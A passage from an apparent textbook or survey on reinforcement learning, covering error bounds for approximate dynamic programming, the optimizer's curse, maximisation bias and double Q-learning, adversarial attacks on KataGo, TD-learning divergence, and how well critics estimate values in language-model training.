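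Only the policy from the last sweep waits in state 3. The earlier policies walk, because the low estimate had not yet reached state 2. Scherrer's remedy uses several of these policies in turn. The agent takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before it, and so on, then starts again with the newest. In the corridor, the agent waits once, then walks, and loses 3.42.

This works because, apart from the errors, the value computed in a sweep is what the agent would get by following the newest policy for one step, the previous one for the next step, and so on. That value may differ greatly from the value of following the newest policy forever. Cycling through the last m policies multiplies the bound by (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ). The table gives the largest possible loss after many sweeps.

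| Errors and policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One set of estimates, off by ε | 18ε | 198ε |
| Error of ε at every sweep, last policy only | 180ε | 19,800ε |
| Same errors, cycling through the last 1/(1 − γ) policies | 28ε | 312ε |
| Same errors, cycling through all policies | 18ε | 198ε |

Cycling takes memory, since the agent has to store 100 policies to obtain the figure of 312. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that never changes, so cycling may also seem odd. Lesner and Scherrer (2018), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, explain it by comparing the agent to one that ignores all rewards after some distant date. The best plan for such an agent changes as the date approaches. If the agent computes this plan backwards from the date, with an error of ε at each step, the errors reduce its value by at most 2ε/(1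 − γ).

Lesner and Scherrer also show that the larger bound is exact for policy iteration and for a range of methods between it and value iteration, although researchers had commonly believed the bound was too pessimistic. They prove that the bound for cycling is exact too, using an example in which a wrong move sends the agent back along a corridor. By the time the agent returns to the same place, the cycle has reached the faulty policy again.

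Using a policy that changes over time also helps when training covers the states unevenly. Conservative Policy Iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, mixes a small share of each new policy into the old one. Its guarantee depends only on how well the training states match those that an optimal policy visits, which an expert may know roughly. But it may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², while the simpler method of switching completely to each new policy needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Scherrer's paper on policy search describes a method that follows each new policy for one step and then the earlier ones, starting with the most recent. It has a guarantee similar to the conservative method's and needs about as few rounds as the simpler one.

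### Looking further ahead

Searching deeper lowers the greedy-policy bound. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, note that looking H steps ahead is the same as running H − 1 exact sweeps of value iteration and then looking one step ahead. The largest error is then γᴴ⁻¹ε, and the bound becomes

2γᴴε/(1 − γ)

Each additional step multiplies the bound by γ. At γ = 0.9, seven more steps are enough to halve it, but at γ = 0.99 this takes 69.

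A lower bound on paper does not mean that every deeper search leads to a better choice, even if the agent has an exact model. Take the corridor again, with γ = 0.9 and a cost of waiting of 1.458. The agent's estimate is 1 too low for the exit and 1 too high for the other states, and there are no further errors. If it looks one or two steps ahead, it does not reach the exit, all its final estimates are equally wrong, and it correctly walks. If it looks three steps ahead, it compares:

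- Walk to the exit: 0.729 × (−1) = −0.729
- Wait once, then walk two steps: −1.458 + 0.729 × 1 = −0.729

The actions tie, and a slightly lower cost would make waiting look better. The agent plans to wait only once, but if it replans after every step, it faces the same choice each time and never walks. It loses 14.58, exactly the bound for H = 3. If it looks four steps ahead, it walks, because avoiding the exit would now take two steps of waiting.

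If the agent had carried out its whole three-step plan before replanning, it would have waited once and lost 1.458. For an agent that always does this, the loss is at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), or about 5.4 here.

Following a deeper plan only part of the time can also leave an agent worse off than keeping its current policy. Efroni and colleagues show this with a tightrope walker. Suppose crossing the rope is worth 1, falling is worth −2, and staying on the ground is worth 0. The walker's current policy is to stay on the ground, and to hesitate and fall if it ever finds itself on the rope. A search two steps ahead finds the best plan, which is to step onto the rope and walk across. If the walker follows this plan with probability one half at each step, and its current policy otherwise, it has an even chance of falling whenever it steps onto the rope. Stepping onto the rope is then worth −0.5 on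 average, which is less than staying on the ground.

A one-step search cannot cause this problem. Once the agent is on the rope, the search selects walking confidently, but it does not select stepping onto the rope as long as the current policy would fall. Efroni and colleagues prove that mixing any share of a one-step greedy policy into the current policy never makes that policy worse, if its values are exact. A deeper search guarantees improvement only if the agent adopts the new policy completely. This matters for learning methods that change their policies gradually, such as Conservative Policy Iteration.

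### Searching with an inaccurate model

The most common reason deeper search makes play worse is an inaccurate model. Each simulated step may add an error, so the simulated future drifts from the real one. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives the example of a robot that pushes objects using a model in which they never roll or slide away. If an object does roll, the robot may keep overcorrecting until it pushes the object off the table.

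Their bound combines both kinds of error. Let α limit the model's error: for every action, the predicted cost is off by at most α, and the errors in the probabilities of the next states add up to at most α. Let c be the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step, and v the difference between the highest and lowest value of a state. The loss is then at most twice the sum of four terms:

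- αHc/2 × γ(1 − γᴴ⁻¹)/((1 − γᴴ)(1 − γ)), for mispredicted states during the search
- αHv/2 × γᴴ/(1 − γᴴ), for mispredicted states at the end of the search
- α/(1 − γ), for errors in the costs
- γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), for errors in the estimated values

The formula holds for an agent that carries out all H steps before planning again. Robots often replan after every step, which can make their loss larger, as the corridor shows.

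For γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1, values between 0 and 10, a value error of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Steps of search | Part due to the model | Part due to the values | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 0.01 | 4.7 |

The bound is lowest at 15 steps. A worse model would make the best depth smaller, and worse value estimates would make it greater. An agent rarely knows either error, so it usually can't calculate the best depth. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead average the estimates from searches of every depth up to H. The robot gives more weight to the deep searches early in training, then shifts it to the shallow ones as its learned values improve. In simulated control tasks with badly biased models, it performed about as well as one that planned with the true model.

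An agent can also look less far ahead by planning with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment by Jiang and others in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each, planned as though the model were correct, and then acted in the real environment. It did best when it planned with an intermediate discount factor, and the best discount factor rose as the agent received more data.

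Jiang's team also proved a bound with the same trade-off, but it is far too pessimistic to use for choosing a discount factor. In these small problems, an agent that followed the bound would ignore the future altogether unless it had at least 50,000 samples of every transition. In the experiment, planning ahead already helped with 50 steps of data in total.

The bound does help explain why too much planning hurts. An agent that ignores the future always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its transition probabilities cannot mislead it. The more weight it gives to the future, the more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in these problems. With more candidates, a poor policy is more likely to look best only because of errors in the model. Arumugam and colleagues call this "planner overfitting". They obtained almost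 the same improvement without changing the discount factor, by having the agent plan as though it would sometimes act at random. This makes it harder for a plan to depend on a precise sequence of mispredicted steps.

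## Why the highest-rated option tends to be overrated

An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than it expected, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. An option is more likely to rank first if the agent has overestimated it, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The curse concerns the gap between what the agent expects and what it gets, whereas the greedy-policy bound limits what the agent can lose by acting on wrong estimates.

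### Three options worth nothing

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of 0. The agent's estimate of each is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the estimates are −0.4, 0.3 and 1.1, the agent picks the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. Over many such decisions, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It grows more and more slowly as the number of options increases, from 0.56 for two options to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

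The agent in this example makes no bad choices, since all the options are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) stresses that the curse is in the forecast, which is too optimistic because the agent has selected whatever looks good.

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the curse does not depend on the normal distribution or on equal options. Let c be the option the agent chooses and b the one that is truly best. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of c is at most that of b. The agent's disappointment (the estimate for c minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate for b. That error averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

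The curse is weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is correct on average. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil there is.

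The curse also weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their program contained an error, which they fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), but Ben-Haim's notes still show the old numbers.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
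|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old numbers match the difference between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, rather than that of the option the agent chose. With a separation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, the best option is worth 1, and the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. Of the corrected disappointment of 0.54, 0.22 arises because the highest estimate exceeds the best option's value on average, and 0.32 arises because the agent sometimes chooses the wrong option.

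### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes the values that options of this kind usually have. Suppose these values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates add independent normal errors with mean zero and variance σ². If the agent's estimate for an option is x, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

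exp( −(v − m)²/(2τ²) − (x − v)²/(2σ²) )

The first term makes values far from the usual ones unlikely, and the second does the same for values far from the estimate. The exponent is quadratic in v, so v again has a normal distribution, whose mean is at its peak. At the peak, the two terms balance:

(v − m)/τ² = (x − v)/σ²

Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

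The agent thus moves each estimate part of the way back towards m, and moves it further if the estimate is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Shrinkage removes the curse because the corrected estimate is already the average true value of options with the same original estimate. The agent chooses by looking only at the estimates, so its choice gives no further information about the option's value.

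For example, let the usual value be 10, and let both τ and σ be 2, so that w is 1/2. Estimates of 14, 11 and 8 become 12, 10.5 and 9. The agent still picks the first option, but it now expects 12 instead of 14. Over many choices among three such options, the highest raw estimate averages 12.4, while the chosen option is worth 11.2 on average. The highest corrected estimate also averages 11.2.

Shrinkage keeps the options in the same order here because the same formula applies to each, so the agent's choice does not change. The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 14 with σ = 4, and option B has an estimate of 12 with σ = 1. The corrected estimates are 10.8 for A and 11.6 for B, so the agent should pick B. Shrinkage can also change the choice between an uncertain option and a sure one. In the example with three options, an agent that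 believed the raw estimate of 14 would turn down a guaranteed 13, although the uncertain option is worth only 12 on average.

A wrong prior can do harm in the same cases. If options of this kind are worth 14 on average, the correct values for A and B are 14 and 12.4. An agent that still assumes an average of 10 picks B and loses 1.6 on average. If all estimates are equally noisy, the same mistake shifts every corrected estimate by the same amount, which makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the ranking. A prior that is too narrow makes the agent dismiss exceptional options. With τ = 2 and σ = 4, an estimate of 30 shrinks to 14, so the agent prefers a sure 15. A prior that is too wide corrects only part of the overestimate.

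Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get these probabilities and describes an alternative that needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest error, measured relative to the uncertainty of each estimate. If the agent needs at least 10, A's estimate can be off by one standard deviation and B's by two, so the agent picks B. If it needs at least 13, only A's estimate is high enough. The agent therefore has to decide which minimum is right instead of which prior is right.

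### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

In a sequence of decisions, overestimating a later option can distort an earlier choice. Gelman considers an agent that will find itself in one of several situations and must then pick one of two options. Suppose every option is worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate in each situation averages 0.56. Averaging over the situations does not reduce this bias, because it is upward in all of them. If offered a sure 0.3 beforehand, the agent would typically refuse and end up with 0.

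Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, repeats this calculation at every step. The agent learns action values from experience. When it takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards a target:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum picks out the highest of several uncertain estimates, so the target tends to be too high. Researchers call this maximisation bias.

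Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz calculated its size in 1993 for a state with m equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give their result for the overestimate in the target:

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The errors for the m actions can be treated as random points on a line from −ε to ε. On average, they divide the line into m + 1 equal parts, so the highest error is on average 2ε/(m + 1) below the top, at ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The agent multiplies this error by the discount factor γ when it computes the target. With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.74 too high on average.

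The bias grows as it passes back through earlier states. Q-learning uses bootstrapping, updating value estimates from other value estimates, so an estimate that is too high raises the target for the state before it, where taking another maximum adds more bias. If every state has ten equally good actions and every update brings new errors of the same size, the total approaches 0.74/(1 − 0.9) = 7.4, although no single error exceeds 1. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the bias in practice differs between states, so it does not cancel out as a uniform bias would, and the agent learns the wrong relative values.

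They also prove a lower bound that does not require the errors to be random or independent. Suppose that all m actions in a state have the same true value, the errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is C, which is greater than zero. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1))

For example, with five actions, four estimates might each be too high by 1 and the fifth too low by 4. C is then 4, and the highest estimate is too high by 1, which is exactly the minimum. The minimum falls as the number of actions grows, but only because it describes lopsided errors like these. With random errors, more actions usually mean more bias.

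### Letting a second estimate judge the choice

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called double Q-learning. The agent learns two sets of action values from different experiences. To compute a target, it picks the action with the highest value in one set and uses that action's value from the other. If three options are each worth 0, the agent still picks one whose value is too high in the first set, but the second set's estimate of that option averages 0.

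In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues tested how much the bias matters in DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values for Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They compared the network's estimates with the rewards its policy went on to earn and found overestimates in all 49 games. The games were deterministic, so chance events in them could not have caused the errors. DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores dropped as its value estimates rose sharply.

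DQN already stored an older copy of its network to keep its targets stable. In the modified version, Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy supplies its value. This brought the estimates much closer to the actual rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. But scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63 to 21.

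The older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so it is a poor substitute for an independent estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's method trains two sets of action values and uses each to evaluate the actions chosen with the other. The two sets share most of one network but learn from different samples of the agent's experience. Compared with Double DQN, this method reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. The average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, rose by 31%.

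Making the two sets more independent lowered the estimates further but did not improve play. With two completely separate networks, the agent often underestimated values, though its average score was still 23% above Double DQN's. In a smaller test on 11 games, giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that networks trained on separate data may have to generalise better, and that sharing layers makes this easier.

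### When estimates are too low

Double Q-learning underestimates values when the actions' true values differ. The second set of estimates is unbiased for the chosen action, but that action is not always the best. In Smith and Winkler's example with a separation of 1, the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average and the best option is worth 1. If both sets have errors of the same size as in that example, the double method underestimates the best value by 0.32, while taking the highest single estimate overestimates it by 0.22.

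Whether overestimation or underestimation does more harm depends on the problem. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes a small test in which the agent can stop and receive 0, or move to a second state with eight actions. Each action gives a random reward within 1 of some average. When the average is −0.1, the agent should stop, but overestimation leads it to the second state, and double Q-learning finds the best policy fastest. When the average is +0.1, the agent should move on. Ordinary Q-learning then learns fastest, because overestimation leads it to explore the second state, while double Q-learning settles on a worse policy.

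Lan and colleagues propose a method with an adjustable bias. The agent keeps N estimates of each action's value, scores each action by its lowest estimate, and picks the action with the highest score. With eight equally good actions, errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and no discounting, their formula gives an average bias of 0.78 for N = 1, 0.40 for N = 2, 0.13 for N = 3 and −0.06 for N = 4. In practice, the N estimates have to share data, so each becomes noisier as N grows. The agent also does not know the size of its errors, so it has to find a good N by trial.

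Underestimation can also sustain itself. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1, or leave for a reward of 1 and then receive 1 at every step forever. Staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Every update adds a random error of up to 1 in either direction.

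If the agent's estimate for the first state is 110, the two actions differ by 10, and errors of this size cannot change which one it picks. But if the estimate is 100.16, staying once and then collecting 100.16 is worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, while leaving is worth 100. This difference is so small that, because of the errors, the agent stays only 62% of the time. The average value of its choice is then 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, or about 100.16, which is the estimate it started with. Because the agent expects to choose badly later, it undervalues staying, which in turn leads it to choose badly.

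An estimate of 101.16 also reproduces itself on average, but if the value of the second state is already correct, lower estimates tend to drift down to 100.16 and higher ones tend to rise to 110. A run of lucky errors can carry the estimate above 101.16, so the agent may be delayed rather than trapped forever. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points, flat places where methods that search for a minimum by going downhill can get stuck. They leave open whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several such points.

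### An opponent who looks for the errors

In all these cases, the agent comes across its own errors by chance, but in a game, an opponent can search for them and steer play towards them. Researchers have studied this with KataGo, an open-source program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

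KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

A much weaker player can beat KataGo without a head start if it knows where KataGo's errors are. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which they estimate makes KataGo far stronger than the best humans. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was winning by exploiting KataGo's errors rather than by playing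 Go well.

The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps only partly. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

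KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost always lost, but new versions of it soon succeeded. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that one beat the December 2023 KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536. The developers added examples of this attack to the training as well. A further attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

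Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computation spent on the defence, won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defence's computation, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

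Their other defence was a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. They look minor to human players, who can defend against all of them about equally well, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it against the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find new attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times the amount needed to learn to resist them.

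## How value estimates are learned, and how accurate they are

The size of an agent's value errors depends on how it learns its estimates. It can learn from complete outcomes, which are correct on average but noisy, or from its own later estimates, which are less noisy but may be wrong. Learning from its own estimates can spread errors from state to state and sometimes makes them grow without limit. Researchers can rarely measure these errors because they would need to know the true values, but language models are an exception. Studies published in 2026 found that when the true value changes greatly within a language model's answer, the estimates barely change in the critic, the network that estimates values during training.

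### Temporal-difference learning

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn the value of a state from experience. With the Monte Carlo method, it waits for a run to end, adds up the discounted rewards that followed the state, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that total. The total is correct on average, but it depends on every chance event in the run, so it varies a lot from run to run.

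Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate after every step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it computes the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds a small fraction of δ to its estimate for s. The TD error is the gap between what the agent expected before the step and what it expects afterward. Like Q-learning, TD learning uses bootstrapping, because the new estimate for s depends on the estimate for s′.

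In harvest-or-invest, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent's estimates are 10 for A and 15 for B. It invests, receives nothing and arrives in B, so the TD error is 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5. If the agent adds a tenth of that to its estimate for A, the estimate rises to 10.35, so the agent has learned from investing before receiving any reward from B. However often it repeats this step, its estimate for A cannot rise above 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 until its estimate for B rises. The true values are 20 for B and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for A.

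An agent can also combine the two methods, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to set the mixture. At λ = 0 the agent relies entirely on the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it uses only actual rewards. A higher λ usually means less bias and more noise.

If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values under reasonable conditions. But with function approximation, even simple formulas for estimating these values can prevent the agent from settling on a good policy (Young and Sutton, 2020, *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*).

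### Estimates that grow without limit

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1996 that bootstrapping can fail in a world with two states, no rewards and no choices. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Because there are no rewards, both states have a true value of 0. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, where w is its only weight, so setting w to 0 would make both estimates exact.

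Suppose γ = 0.9 and w starts at 1, which makes the estimates 1 and 2. The agent runs one sweep of value iteration. State 2 comes next from either state, so the new target for both is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No single w produces 1.8 for both states, so the agent chooses the w that minimises the total squared error:

(w − 1.8)² + (2w − 1.8)²

The minimum is at w = 1.08. Each further sweep also multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 2,200 after 100 sweeps. The estimates move further from the truth with every sweep, even though each fit is the best possible. In general, a sweep multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the estimates diverge whenever γ is above 5/6.

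The sweep reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8. The fit then increases it to 2.16, because raising w to bring state 1's estimate closer to its target pushes state 2's estimate above its target.

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, function approximation, and off-policy learning (learning from another policy's data) the "deadly triad". In off-policy data, states appear in different proportions than they would under the agent's own policy. In the example, the fit gives both states equal weight, although an agent in this world passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2.

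Removing any one ingredient solves the problem here:

- **No bootstrapping:** the targets are the actual rewards, which are all 0, so the first fit sets w to 0.
- **No function approximation:** with a separate entry for each state, every sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9.
- **No off-policy data:** in a run of ten steps, the agent is in state 1 once and in state 2 nine times. If the fit uses these proportions, each sweep multiplies w by about 0.92, and the estimates shrink towards 0.

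Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning converges for a fixed policy if the estimates are weighted sums of features and the data come from that policy. The deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data does not always cause divergence. DQN combines all three, yet its median score over 49 Atari games was close to a human player's.

### Cycling between policies and settling on the worst one

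An agent that keeps changing its policy can still run into problems when it learns from its own policy's data. Young and Sutton demonstrate this with three small worlds. The agent starts in state A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going right always earns 2 in total, and going left earns 0. The agent's formula has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

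The agent repeatedly fits its formula to the true values of the states its current policy visits, then switches to the greedy policy. In all three worlds, the fit is exact for every state the agent visits. The first move brings no reward, so the greedy policy compares the estimates for B and C.

In one of the worlds, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. While the agent goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. The formula then gives C a value of 1 as well, so going right looks better. Once the agent goes right, it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Now B also gets a value of 3, so the agent goes left again, and the cycle never ends.

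| True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates for B and C while going left | Estimates for B and C while going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1, so it switches | 3 and 2, so it switches | Cycles forever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1, so it stays | −1 and 2, so it stays | Keeps the policy it started with |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1, so it stays | 3 and 2, so it switches | Always ends up going left |

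The last world is the most troubling, because the agent abandons the best policy even if it starts with that policy. Its average error over the states it visits is zero, but its choice depends on a state it does not visit. The greedy-policy bound still holds, since it depends on the largest error over all states, which is large here.

All of this can happen without bootstrapping, since the agent fits its formula to true values. Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two methods that train a policy with a critic, and all three consistently ended up going left in the last world. A small neural network learned the same bad policy in 23 of 30 runs and kept switching between policies in the other seven. A network with four hidden units instead of two learned to go right, though slowly. Larger networks help, but Young and Sutton expect agents to face worlds far larger than any network can represent.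 They point out that Atari games are a misleading test, because a typical game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes and the networks that play it can take up more than 4,000 kilobytes.

Policy-gradient methods avoid both the cycling and the attraction to the worst policy. They adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if good outcomes followed them. A policy-gradient method that uses actual outcomes may still get stuck on a mediocre policy, but it doesn't tend to leave the best policy it can represent. Most reinforcement learning for language models works this way.

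### How a critic enters the training of a language model

Developers often train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and there is usually no discounting. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

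Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method from 2017, trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is typically a copy of the model that outputs a single number instead of text. In the simplest version, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the critic's estimate of that reward just before the token. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

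Here the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors don't bias the policy update. Suppose the model chooses with equal probability between X, which leads to a correct answer, and Y, which leads to a wrong one. Choosing X raises the preference for X by half of X's advantage, and choosing Y lowers it by half of Y's advantage.

| Baseline | Push if the model chose X | Push if the model chose Y | Average push |
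|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The average push is the same for every baseline, because an error in the baseline raises one push by as much as it lowers the other. But a bad baseline adds noise. If a batch contains three Xs and one Y, a baseline of 10 gives a total push of −8.5, which moves the model away from the correct answer, while a baseline of 0.5 gives a total of 1. PPO also limits the size of its updates and may reuse the same data several times. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in the baseline can then change the updates in ways that do not average out.

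Errors in the critic's estimates bias the update if those estimates replace the outcome. Suppose the agent bootstraps from the state after each choice, and the critic wrongly estimates a value of 0.2 for the state after X and 0.6 for the state after Y. The average push toward X is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1, so training makes Y, the wrong answer, more likely, and more data does not help. An agent that used the critic to choose its actions would pick Y immediately.

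In PPO, λ controls how much the advantage relies on bootstrapping. With λ at 0.95, the actual outcome has a weight of only about 0.00004 for a token 200 steps before the end of an answer. Developers therefore often set λ to 1 for long answers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all methods for language models learn from complete outcomes and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

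### Comparing groups of answers instead

If the critic is only a baseline, a baseline that takes less compute may be good enough. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in the correct answers has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones has an advantage of −0.25. The original method also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

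GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers have since dropped the critic because it takes up memory, complicates training and gives unreliable estimates.

The group average does not distinguish between the steps of an answer. If a model reasons correctly for two pages and makes a mistake in the last line, training discourages all of it equally. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer receives the same reward, and training must wait for the slowest answer in each group. These drawbacks matter more as tasks get longer. A critic may do better, depending on how accurately it estimates the changes in value within an answer.

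### What critics miss

With a language model, a researcher can check a value estimate by stopping an answer at any point, having the model complete it many times from exactly that text, and finding the fraction of completions that are correct. This fraction is itself an estimate of the value, with a standard error of at most about 0.11 for 20 completions and about 0.03 for 256.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this method to build the State Value Estimation Benchmark. For the main test, they took about 5,000 unfinished answers to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems and completed each answer 20 times. They trained a PPO critic while keeping the language model fixed, and compared the critic with the group average from 40 answers.

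On problems outside its training data, the critic's estimates were off by 0.161 on average, and the group average was off by 0.164. The critic had learned roughly how hard each problem was, but very little about how an individual answer was going. Training it on the test problems reduced its error only to 0.152. Some of the measured error comes from the reference values, which were each estimated from just 20 completions, so even a perfect critic could have a measured error of up to about 0.09.

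The benchmark also covers science, general questions and programming. The table shows the average error for a larger model, with a critic that has already trained on the test problems.

| Method | Numerical problems | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
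| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two sampled completions | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three sampled completions | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

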